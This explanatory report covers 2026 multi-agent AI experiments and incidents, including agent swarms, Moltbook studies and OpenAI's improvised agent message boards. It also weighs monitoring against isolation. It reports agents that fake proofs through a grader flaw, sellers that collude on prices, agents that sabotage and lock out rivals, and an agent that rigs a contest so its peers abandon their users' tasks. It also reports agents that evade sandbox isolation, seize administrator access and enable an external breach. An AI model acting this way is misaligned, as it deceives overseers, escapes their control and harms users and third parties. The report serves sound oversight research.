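| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on honest proofs and never noticed |

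Only 38 of the 100 agents knew about the exploit, and 24 of those (63%) opposed it. Because most of the agents that had the opportunity to cheat refused, The Next Web goes too far in concluding that the instruction not to cheat failed entirely. Some of them might have refused without the instruction, though, and the experiment had no control group that didn't receive it.

The converts stopped taking the instruction seriously when they saw that nobody enforced it. Prover-mu at first feared losing credit, but after watching its peers' fake proofs pass, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Competition also encouraged cheating, because each problem locked permanently to the first agent whose proof the grader accepted. An honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and lose the problem to a fake that took almost no effort. Prover-nu tried to compete "with math alone" but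 switched to cheating after cheaters repeatedly claimed problems before it could.

One whistleblower, Prover-beta, inspected the library, told three peers privately that the proofs were fake and filed complaints. It also announced in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until somebody restored the rules. Another, Prover-rho, confirmed in a private test that the exploit worked, declined to submit the result, posted a public warning and quit. Other whistleblowers proposed repairs to the grader. Clark notes that some converts did too, so an agent could report the flaw and exploit it in the same run.

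Agents responded very differently in July, when refusals were rare and no agent is known to have alerted a human. Several differences might explain this. DeepMind's agents had an explicit ban and an address for complaints. They were also a whole population, whereas most of the agents that found the July board were already looking for a way to cheat. Finally, DeepMind's agents had something to lose, because a fake proof took a problem away from every honest agent. In July each agent had its own task, so one agent's cheating didn't harm the others. Some of the whistleblowing may therefore have been a complaint about unfair competition rather than a defence of the rules. Researchers could test this by giving every agent its own copy of the problems and seeing whether as many still objected.

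### Why the whistleblowers failed

The whistleblowers had no power over the library, the grader or the other agents, so they could not dispute a proof, remove it or penalise whoever had submitted it. They could only persuade the other agents or appeal to the organisers, who weren't reading.

Persuasion was too slow to protect the problems, since Prover-rho wrote in its public post that all of them had already been solved with the exploit. An agent working on a hard proof for half an hour could miss the whole episode, and most of the swarm did.

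Even a faster warning might not have helped much, because agents could use the exploit as soon as they learned about it but had no effective way to stop others from using it. If all 100 agents had noticed it and had split in the same proportions as the 38 that did, about 63 would have objected and 37 would have cheated. With more than twice as many cheaters as there actually were, the open problems would probably have run out sooner.

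The boycott had a similar weakness. A strike deprives the employer of work, but when prover-beta stopped submitting proofs, the cheaters just had one fewer competitor, and the organisers did not know it had stopped.

tbreak quotes Paglieri and colleagues as calling the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". They argue that exploiters tend to stay ahead when designers repair graders one flaw at a time, and that a swarm also needs sanctions and ways to settle disputes. Still, a better grader would have prevented this episode. Several agents suggested the obvious repair of checking that each proof matched the original statement. That is feasible in formal mathematics, where a computer can verify the whole argument. It is much harder for tasks such as writing a report, so the case for other safeguards is stronger there.

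The researchers also note that the objectors relied on the same open channels as the cheaters. Prover-beta could inspect the fake proofs because every agent could see the library. The Next Web takes this to mean that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. Isolation would not have stopped prover-theta, which found the exploit alone, but it would have stopped other agents from copying the method from the library. Those that didn't discover it themselves would have had to carry on honestly or give up. The library therefore increased both the cheating and the opposition to it.

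### How far one swarm can be trusted as evidence

The 100 agents influenced one another, so their percentages can't be read like those from a survey, where respondents answer separately. If the three peers that prover-beta contacted objected because of its message, then prover-beta alone accounts for four of the 24 whistleblowers, including itself. If prover-theta had found the exploit ten minutes into the run, when most problems were still open, all four percentages might have been different. For estimating how often agents respond in each way, the run is a single observation of one swarm, with one model and one flawed grader.

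The Next Web and tbreak report that the same split into groups appeared in other independent runs. The result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but it doesn't mean that about a quarter of agents will object in general.

At least one whistleblower, Prover-phi, also suspected that the organisers had planted the open problems to test whether agents would cheat. If many agents had the same suspicion, they may object less often during ordinary work than they did in this run.

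Copies of one model often make the same choice, as when most of Anthropic's game-building agents picked the same branch name, but identical weights don't guarantee that a swarm will all cheat or all refuse. Here, copies that knew about the same exploit made opposite choices. They had different personas and had seen different things by the time they had to decide. An agent that had just lost a problem to a fake was in a different position from one that had only come across a strange proof.

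### When agents can remove the cheaters

DeepMind has since tested what happens when agents do have some power. For its second paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern* (December 2026), it again used 100 agents and 71 Lean problems, but ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions. Most agents ran on newer models from the Gemini 4 family. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports that in some conditions the agents could review one another's work and impose sanctions, and juries decided the cases.

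Without these powers, 44 to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent. In the first swarm, 34 of the 71 accepted solutions (48%) were fakes. In the tests with these powers, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender, and punished no honest agents. Nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other.

This is much stronger evidence than the first run. The researchers compared swarms with and without the powers, so the newer models alone can't explain the difference. The result supports the claim that the first whistleblowers lacked authority rather than willingness.

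Juries made up of peers were also vulnerable, because a dishonest coalition of around half the agents could take them over and use them to remove honest agents. A simple model, in which a jury of five agents drawn at random decides by majority, shows why the coalition's size matters so much. A coalition with 14% of the population, the share that cheated in the first run, would control about 2% of juries. With 30% it would control 16%, and with 50% it would control half. Each honest agent it expelled would increase its share. If a coalition of 50 in a population of 100 expelled ten honest agents, it would make up 50 of the remaining 90 and control about 60% of juries.

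Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeovers better. They make it harder for a coalition to win control through numbers alone, though somebody has to choose the jurors. Resisting large coalitions matters more for AI agents than for people, because a flaw shared by every copy of a model could produce a very large coalition without any organiser. These results are consistent with *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), which concludes that enforcement can shape how agents behave, but only if its designers expect it to become part of the system it governs.

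Rules that agents make for themselves may also stop helping when resources run out. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends a simulation in which agents share a fishery that collapses if they catch too much. The agents could write and vote on rules, fine those that overfished, move resources between members or exile a member. Self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but gave no advantage when scarcity was fatal. Agents in DeepMind's swarm lost only credit when the problems ran out, so the swarm experiments provide little evidence about how well juries would work among agents with more at stake.

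### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic got a more encouraging result in August 2026, when it gave 45 agents a forum and had them search open-source projects for security flaws. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent then decided whether each flaw was real and new. Anthropic compared this setup with its standard method, in which independent agents each search an assigned part of the code.

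The main comparison used the model Claude Mythos Preview.

| | Swarm with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 102,000 | about 310,000 |

The swarm found nearly 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, using about four times as many tokens. But it could search anywhere, while the independent agents were told to concentrate on each project's core directories. Roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside those directories. If we count only the 133 or so flaws inside them, but all of the swarm's tokens, the swarm used around 203,000 tokens per flaw, compared with 310,000 for the independent agents. Anthropic nevertheless describes the two methods as comparable on this measure, and because the independent agents found only 21 flaws, luck could explain part of the gap.

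The wider search area therefore accounts for much of the swarm's advantage. How much the forum contributed is unclear, because Anthropic didn't run a swarm that could search freely but not communicate. The best evidence that the forum helped is that the agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such specialisation to outperform uncoordinated searching in future.

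Anthropic also calls the methods largely complementary, since only 12 flaws were found by both. However, the overlap could not have exceeded 21, because the independent agents found only 21 flaws in total. The swarm found over half of those, while the independent agents found less than a tenth of what the swarm did.

Two of the conditions that encouraged cheating in DeepMind's first swarm were missing here. Each submission had to pass checks by other agents and a separate judge, and a false report did not lock anyone out of a project. Anthropic reports no widespread faking of findings. It did not vary these rules, so we can't attribute the result entirely to them, but a shared forum clearly doesn't have to fill up with fraud.

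A forum also can't make up for a weaker model. With the same arrangement, a swarm running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

### When agents depend on each other's work

Searching for flaws is easy to divide up, because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's result. Anthropic tried a harder task, asking swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents again had a forum, and they also shared a code repository. Some swarms were told only in general terms to form teams. Others were given a list of roles, or had one agent act as chief executive and assign the work.

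These arrangements made little difference, and all the games were bad. The choice of model mattered more. In the 80-agent swarms, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code and completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, but largely by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high completion rate with substantial work on shared code.

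All of these swarms had somewhere to discuss their plans, so the lack of a channel can't explain the conflicts. Agents may have been poor at deciding what to tell the others. Another Anthropic experiment tested this more directly. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while each fact favouring the right one was known to only one agent. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

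Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Tossing a coin would have been right 50% of the time, so most groups would have done better by guessing than by discussing. These groups agreed on what everyone already knew, and the decisive facts either never came up or did not change the result.

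Agents can also trust their peers too much. In another experiment, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four other agents, one of which sometimes lied. It could detect the lies by comparing the reports, but nobody warned it that any source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing the correct route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

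Making agents more sceptical of unusual reports would make them harder to deceive, but also more likely to dismiss the one colleague who has the decisive fact. Anthropic argues that people manage this trade-off with institutions such as reputation and peer review, which agents mostly lack. The July agents' false belief about their grader shows how harmful that lack can be.

### Prices and queues

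Agents sometimes coordinate very well in ways that harm other people. In Anthropic's pricing game, sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices, and sellers without one used the public listings to match each other's prices.

Economists call this setting Bertrand competition. If sellers have the same costs and buyers choose the cheapest, each seller gains by slightly undercutting the rest, until the price falls to cost. But undercutting can reduce a seller's total profit when the game is repeated. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 for a product, charge 16 and share 90 sales a round. Each earns 180. A seller that cuts its price to 15.99 takes all 90 sales and earns about 539, roughly what it would otherwise earn in three rounds. If the others respond by cutting their prices to 10, it earns nothing after that. Undercutting therefore earns less overall if the game lasts more than three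 rounds and rivals can see the cut and respond this way.

A private channel lets sellers agree on the price sooner. One agent opened the first round by writing that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". The public listings alone showed whether any seller had undercut the others, and a market can hardly hide its prices from buyers. Anthropic does not report how high prices rose in each version, so the private channel may still have left buyers worse off.

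Agents in the job-queue experiment had the opposite problem. They would all have gained from restraint but had no way to arrange it. The central forum that Anthropic suggests could give them a way to do so, though the company adds that success would depend on the agents' instructions, their motives and how inclined the model is to collaborate.

If 100 agents each check a queue 30 times a second, they send 3,000 requests a second. If they use a forum to agree to check once a minute each, they send fewer than two a second. But if one agent goes back to 30 checks a second while the other 99 keep to the agreement, it will send about 95% of the requests and probably get most of the places. The forum would need some way to limit that agent, or the others would have a reason to do the same.

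Talking alone may not produce an agreement to cooperate. When Anthropic let agents communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

### Contradictory orders

Anthropic also studied agents whose instructions conflicted. Three instances of the same model shared a machine, and each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time, so the results depend less on chance than those of a single swarm.

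Agents on every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work. Many conflicts ended when one agent locked the others out, and some ended when all but one gave up. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

The truces began when agents realised that their rivals were following different orders, not being hostile. They had no forum, so they left apologies and proposals in text files and in the notes attached to code changes, then cleaned up the damage. Anthropic didn't test whether a shared venue would have helped, but if agents had been able to announce their tasks in one before starting, they might have discovered that their orders conflicted before anyone did any harm.

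The Mythos models often locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards, so a high rate of truces doesn't mean that a model behaved peacefully throughout. Anthropic warns that a more capable model can take forceful action sooner and isn't necessarily better at cooperating.

A truce also does not always serve the people who gave the orders. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two abandoned the tasks their users had given them. In many other successful truces, the agents explained the contradiction and asked a human to decide.

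## What do social sites built for agents show?

On Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch, agents have written millions of messages but seem to have done very little work together. Their owners let them use the site, but they had no shared task. OpenAI's agents had overlapping tasks and achieved far more together, without permission, on a German wiki and a package store. This suggests that agents need a reason to use one another's answers more than they need a site designed for them, though the cases also differ in other ways.

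### Who runs the agents on Moltbook?

Matt Schlicht built Moltbook in January 2026 with his agent, Clawd Clawderberg, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. It works like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down.

Members of the public own the agents on Moltbook. Owners run their agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer, and then tell them to join the site (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes posting as a side activity for agents whose main work is writing code or acting as personal assistants.

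Agents return to Moltbook on a timer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that joining adds Moltbook to an agent's "heartbeat", a list of chores that OpenClaw carries out at set intervals. Each time, the agent downloads instructions from Moltbook and follows them by reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The interval was about four hours until 5 February, when Moltbook cut it to 30 minutes. The instructions also urged agents to "be the friend who shows up". An agent's return is therefore weak evidence that it found anything useful there.

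It is hard to tell how many people are behind the agents. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents within days of launching. The security firm Wiz, cited in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), found that about 17,000 people controlled them, or 88 agents each on average. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, found 106,916 owners' accounts on the social network X, nearly all with one agent. Wiz counted every registration, including agents that never posted, while Zerhoudi's team counted only profiles linked to an owner. Even the team's count may overstate the number of people, since 71% of the owners' accounts had neither a picture nor a description and one person could have made several. In March, Moltbook claimed 2.8 million agents, but owners had verified fewer than 200,000, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the 'Reddit for AI'*.

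Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* quotes Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, on the value of the site's registry, "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". Digital Today reported that Moltbook changed its terms days later to make users responsible for whatever their agents do.

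The site is still running, but most of its agents are no longer active. De Marzo and colleagues followed it until 6 October and collected 4.2 million posts by about 185,000 active agents. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90%. By October, agents were adding about 10,000 posts a day, and only a few dozen new agents started participating each day.

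### How much do the agents interact?

Four studies of the first weeks reached similar results. *Agents in the Wild* covers 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined ten public data sets to follow agents for a month. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected the most material, 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used a smaller sample but also tried to separate agents' own posts from those people had prompted.

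Reciprocity in the table is the share of links that run both ways. If agent A has commented on B's posts, the link is reciprocal when B has also commented on A's.

| Study | Agents | Period | Reciprocity | Depth of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agents in the Wild* | 27,269 | 9 days | 4.1% | 88.8% of comments were shallow |
| Li | 22,020 | 10 days | 1.1% | 93.8% of comments answered a post directly |
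| Feng and colleagues | 148,335 | 1 month | 2.9% | 0.5% of conversations included a reply to a reply |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | about 121,000 | 40 days | 3.3% | 85.6% of discussions had no reply to any comment |

The agreement counts for less because the samples come from the same site and overlap in time. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their figure with 30 to 60% in human online communities and 22% on Twitter, but the Twitter figure counts who follows whom, which takes less effort than commenting. In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting (2026) doubts that such comparisons are useful at all, since agents and people have different motivations and ways of communicating.

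*Agents in the Wild* also reports that adversarial posts drew six times as much engagement as normal ones. Engagement doesn't necessarily mean approval. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts by agents with a negative reputation score averaged 63 comments, apparently because they set off waves of automated replies. One post had more than 25,000 comments and two upvotes.

### Can timing reveal human prompting?

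People were behind some of the posts that made Moltbook famous. In one, an agent seemed to rally others to invent a secret language, but human users had staged the post by exploiting the site's poor security, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. Li tried to detect human influence more generally from the timing of agents' posts.

The test relies on the heartbeat, which should make an agent left to itself post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can tell it to post at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average, which gives the coefficient of variation. Gaps of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours give about 0.1, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours have the same average but give more than 1. Li took a value below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a value above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

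Of the 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 26.5% looked autonomous, 36.8% looked prompted, and the rest fell in between. The other 14,213 agents had posted too rarely to classify.

An autonomous agent can easily look irregular. If it wakes every four hours but posts only half the time, its coefficient is about 0.7, in the middle group. Interruptions have a larger effect. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours in early February because of a security breach. An agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours might have 20 four-hour gaps and one 48-hour gap around the shutdown. Its coefficient would be over 1.5, and the test would classify it as prompted by a person. Li doesn't describe removing the shutdown from the calculation. The change to a 30-minute heartbeat on the last day of the sample could have had a similar effect.

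Scripts can also act at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues checked the 100 busiest agents that were still active at the end of their study and found irregular timing in 99 of them. Many of these agents typically left less than a minute between actions, and the busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too short for a person to have typed each message.

The test can also misclassify people as autonomous agents. Someone who posts three times at random moments has at least a one-in-three chance of scoring below 0.5, because two gaps are too few to show a pattern. A person can also write posts and schedule them at regular intervals.

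Li tested the method mainly by looking at the restart after the shutdown. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li infers that human-operated agents came back first. But the shutdown left a long gap in the record of any agent that posted both before and after it, which would make the agent's timing look more irregular whoever controlled it. Every owner also had to log their agent in again, so the first agents to return were those with attentive owners, who may not have been telling them what to post.

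Li also looked for the first agent to post about each of six viral themes, including machine consciousness and a religion called Crustafarianism. Three of these agents looked prompted, one was in the middle group, and two had posted too little to classify, so none looked autonomous. This is weak evidence because only four of the six could be classified. If four agents were picked at random from all the agents classified in the study, there would be a 29% chance that none of them looked autonomous.

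### Religions without conversation

*Agents in the Wild* reports that agents developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days, but it calls their sociality an illusion. Human involvement could have exaggerated both findings, since a person can prompt an agent to found a church or run a script that posts shallow comments. Li found that four accounts, probably run by one operator, wrote 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on 5 February.

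Differences in what the researchers measured probably explain more of the difference in their findings. An agent can announce a church and offer 63 seats for prophets without anyone replying. A study that sorts posts by topic will count this as religious activity, while one that counts replies will find no interaction. Li found that on average 91% of the material on the viral themes was in top-level posts rather than replies, which means few agents were discussing these ideas with one another.

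The figures for depth also depend on which discussions researchers include. A discussion with a single comment can't contain a reply to a comment, and small discussions are common on Moltbook. When De Marzo and colleagues removed spam and looked only at discussions with at least 25 comments, just 13.2% were flat. But the typical discussion in this group was only three levels deep, and larger ones were barely deeper.

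Trade on the site also needed little conversation. Feng and colleagues found that 57.2% of posts in their data were commands for mbc-20, a token system on Moltbook. Agents posted 356,389 of them on 9 February. An agent can create a token by posting a line of code, so this kind of market can be busy without any cooperation.

The evidence for shared norms is stronger. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the token flood in communities not devoted to tokens, and 34% of these complained about it. But Moltbook's agents rarely backed such complaints with downvotes, a mild penalty that the whistleblowers in DeepMind's first experiment lacked. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, posts received 19,340 downvotes and more than 3 million upvotes.

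Moltbook's instructions may partly explain the shallow exchanges, but they seem to have affected how much agents wrote more than whether they talked to each other. Until about 1 March, the instructions didn't tell agents to check for replies, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. Moltbook then made replying the first priority. Over the next four days, the share of discussions in which the author took part barely changed, going from 13.1% to 12.7%. The new instructions also told agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%.

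Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance doesn't, but one of their examples is weaker than it appears. After Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion in its main community, the number of cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%. Other posts fell almost as much, so the share of posts about cryptocurrency dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Had that share stayed the same, cryptocurrency posts would still have fallen by about 80%.

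### Why did improvised boards produce more joint work?

Agents may have benefited from one another despite low reciprocity. On the German wiki, an agent could use an answer left by another agent that had already stopped, and had no reason to reply. Researchers studying Moltbook would count that as a one-way link, even though such reuse was what made the wiki useful. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) allows for a similar possibility, suggesting that agents' social behaviour, if it exists, may look very different from human conversation.

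A better comparison is whether agents used what others had written to get something done, and studies of Moltbook show little sign that they did. Zerhoudi and colleagues' classifier found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the posts they answered. But these studies mostly measured conversation, so they could have missed an agent that read a useful tip and applied it elsewhere.

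The obvious explanation for the difference is that the wiki agents were answering the same questions. A personal assistant on Moltbook has less use for what a stranger's assistant has done.

Copying is a possible rival explanation. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied 1,201 usernames that had written on the wiki's task pages. When an agent added to a page for the first time, its chance of picking a given page was close to that page's share of the last 100 edits. Agents also copied parts of usernames and the phrasing of messages. Simple simulations reproduced these patterns without assuming that agents considered how useful a page was.

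But agents on Moltbook also followed what was recent. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through new posts in the feed. On the wiki, recent edits often led other agents to answers they still needed, while the newest posts on Moltbook were often token commands. Copying can explain how agents gather in one place, but gathering there helps them only if what they copy is useful.

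On 18 June, 753 usernames on the wiki posted links to a government data set. According to the same study, these agents had no timed rounds and no group working on the same questions. They used the same site as the agents that exchanged answers, but they never wrote on a task page. This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because the researchers used task pages to separate the two groups. The stored links may also have helped somebody.

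In Anthropic's experiments with designed forums, agents searching for software flaws worked productively, so a venue doesn't have to be improvised to be useful. Agents building games also shared a goal but made bad games, so a shared task gives agents a reason to cooperate but doesn't ensure that they cooperate well.

Several other differences could have contributed:

- **The agents.** OpenAI's agents were close copies trained for teamwork, whereas Moltbook's have many owners and different personalities.
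- **How they arrived.** Many of OpenAI's agents were stuck or short of time when they found a board. Moltbook's agents came because their owners sent them.
- **Who could post.** Spammers could flood Moltbook with scripts, whereas only agents inside OpenAI's systems could write to the package store.
- **Which cases became known.** People heard about the improvised boards because they grew. Agents also left notes in Wikimedia's Etherpad, and those apparently led to no coordination.

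Researchers could isolate the effect of shared tasks by running two copies of a Moltbook-like site with the same models and instructions, and giving the agents on only one copy overlapping work. If those agents reused one another's answers much more often, that would directly support the hypothesis.

People have also deliberately set up smaller sites, such as Slowboard and an agent commons that followed the wiki incident. Their makers present them as places for agents, but that doesn't show how agents use them. Records of whether visiting agents had work in common, and whether later visitors used what earlier ones left, would make these sites useful evidence too.

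## Is it safer to watch a venue than to close every channel?

A monitored venue would probably reduce harm if operators added it to isolation, but the events of 2026 give little reason to replace isolation with one. OpenAI's agents found a new channel soon after they lost an old one, but their messages were in readable text. Staff twice noticed agents using the package store as a message board before the attack on Hugging Face, and the attack still went ahead.

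### The case for a permitted place to talk

Supporters of a venue argue that it is hard to keep every agent away from every channel. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a usable channel and leaving a message there. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or about 95%. One message may be enough, because other agents can find it. To reduce the overall chance to 3%, the company would have to cut each agent's chance a hundredfold.

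If some agents are going to talk anyway, it is better for them to do so where people can read it. Clark writes that unplanned communication between agents is among what has worried him most about the recent incidents. But he suggests that the key to aligning agents may be "giving them communication tools and monitoring them", since people monitoring a channel can see when agents use it to plan cheating. Paglieri and colleagues, whom he quotes, want developers to provide open channels with records that others can check. They argue that this "enables both human oversight and decentralized audit by the agents themselves".

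A venue could also give a stuck agent a legitimate way to ask for help. According to OpenAI, the note that an agent left in the package store on 12 May read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" If the agent had posted this where staff were reading, someone could have supplied the file or withdrawn the task. Answering such requests need not take much work, because many agents share the same problem. In ExploitGym, for example, staff would have had to look into only the 198 unsolved tasks, however many agents asked about them.

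Agents could use the same venue to report misconduct. Few of the July agents considered alerting a human, so a reporting page would have changed little unless it prompted others to consider it too. DeepMind's first experiment suggests that a page might do this, since agents there had an address for complaints and sent many. However, those agents were also losing credit to the cheaters, which gave them another reason to complain.

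### The case for closing channels

Isolation is meant to prevent harmful exchanges, whereas a monitor can only catch them once they have begun. Isolation also keeps test scores meaningful, because a friendly hint from another agent invalidates a result just as a stolen password does. To protect scores, a monitor would have to block nearly every useful message.

OpenAI's response to the July attack relied heavily on isolation. The company now requires high-risk code written by its models to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It is also restricting or replacing shared services, such as the package store, that could be used to bypass those controls. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company stopped giving its most advanced models internet access during training in October. OpenAI's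 *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company treats research differently from products partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

OpenAI uses both isolation and monitoring. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes sandboxing models during research and monitoring them closely once staff begin to use them.

Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around limits on what it could fetch. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Its reasons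 for cutting access had little to do with agents meeting, since none of these categories involves one agent messaging another. A venue could have helped only if Claude had stopped to ask for advice there. Cutting off the live web prevents such actions whether or not an agent is in contact with others.

A breach of isolation is also much easier to recognise than a harmful conversation. If a model that should be offline reaches the internet, something has gone wrong, and software can respond automatically. OpenAI's system now stops the job when this happens, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A message in a permitted venue might be a request for help, a joke or the start of an attack, and somebody has to judge which it is.

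A company can isolate only the agents it runs, and only while they don't need outside access. Customers buy agents partly so that the agents can browse websites and install software. No single company can stop other companies' agents from meeting on a public wiki. The case for a venue is therefore stronger on the open web than in a company's own training runs.

### How quickly the board came back

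OpenAI brought its rebuilt package store online early on 6 July, which erased the old messages. It had also removed the login that agents shared and restricted the requests they could make. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents were messaging one another again by a different route.

The gap of about two and a half days makes the wipe look more effective than it was, because cyber evaluations were paused for much of that time. The first agents in the data that Wijk and colleagues examined started at around 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI dates the first new message to 16:01 the next day. The agents therefore took about 19 hours to post a new message, with no old messages to guide them, though their model's training had overlapped with the earlier board.

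This is good evidence that deleting messages doesn't stop agents from communicating. It is weaker evidence against isolation, because OpenAI's staff were repairing a break-in, not trying to close a message board, and the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand what the messages meant. The agents could still write to a shared service.

Later events are a better test. In September, weeks after OpenAI had announced its new controls, an agent reached the internet from a training sandbox. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the agent ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack its defences, and its October post lists communication across isolated tasks among their findings. Because the models found this gap in a test, it doesn't show that the defences failed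 in use. But it does suggest that even a company trying hard to separate its agents can't assume it has succeeded.

Deletion can still be worthwhile. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. Clearing the store after the first attack would have made this harder. The next day, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and it later removed the package store from that research environment.

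### Why didn't readable messages lead to action?

OpenAI had several chances to act before the attack. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store and treated this mainly as a security flaw to fix.

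The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came on 19 July, eight days after the first breach at Hugging Face. It was triggered by unusual login activity, not by anyone reading the board. Even on the public German wiki, the moderator mistook the agents' early lists of links for spam.

A permitted venue might have avoided part of this problem. Staff assigned to read it would have expected messages there and known whom to tell about a worrying one. But the failure on 27 June was one of judgement. The responders already knew that agents were exchanging messages and decided to let them continue. People reading an official forum could make the same decision.

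Gaps in monitoring also contributed. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not monitored every training and testing job in which models used tools. The company is now extending its monitoring and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to pause.

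If each step took as long as these targets allow, OpenAI would stop the agents about an hour after the activity was discovered. That would have been quick enough in July, when 19 hours passed between an agent posting Hugging Face credentials on the board and the first breach. It would have been too slow for DeepMind's first experiment, where the cheating was over in 27 minutes. Nearly all the delay comes before the decision, so the 35-second figure matters less than it may seem to.

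OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company is judging the system against an incident it already understands, and an alert had not been enough in June. The monitoring also reads agents' chains of thought, so it can detect a plan even if the agent never posts it. An operator that can read its own agents' reasoning therefore gains less from a venue. The gain should be greater where agents belong to many owners, because no owner can read the chains of thought of the others' agents, but all of them could read a public forum.

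### What it costs to read everything

Wijk and colleagues' investigation shows how much material agents can produce in a few days. The part of the store that held the July board contained about 20 million files and folders, and the researchers worked directly with only 1.2 million of them. They spent about $400,000 in model credits over six days, or roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts. Their AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages of reports, more than the researchers could check closely.

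Monitoring a venue would take less work than these figures suggest. Of the 20 million items, about 18.8 million didn't appear to be messages, and most of the rest were fragments of files, which left about 63,000 messages. If each were 50 tokens long, they would total about 3 million tokens, no more than one long transcript. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 175 hours, so five people could have kept up during the five days.

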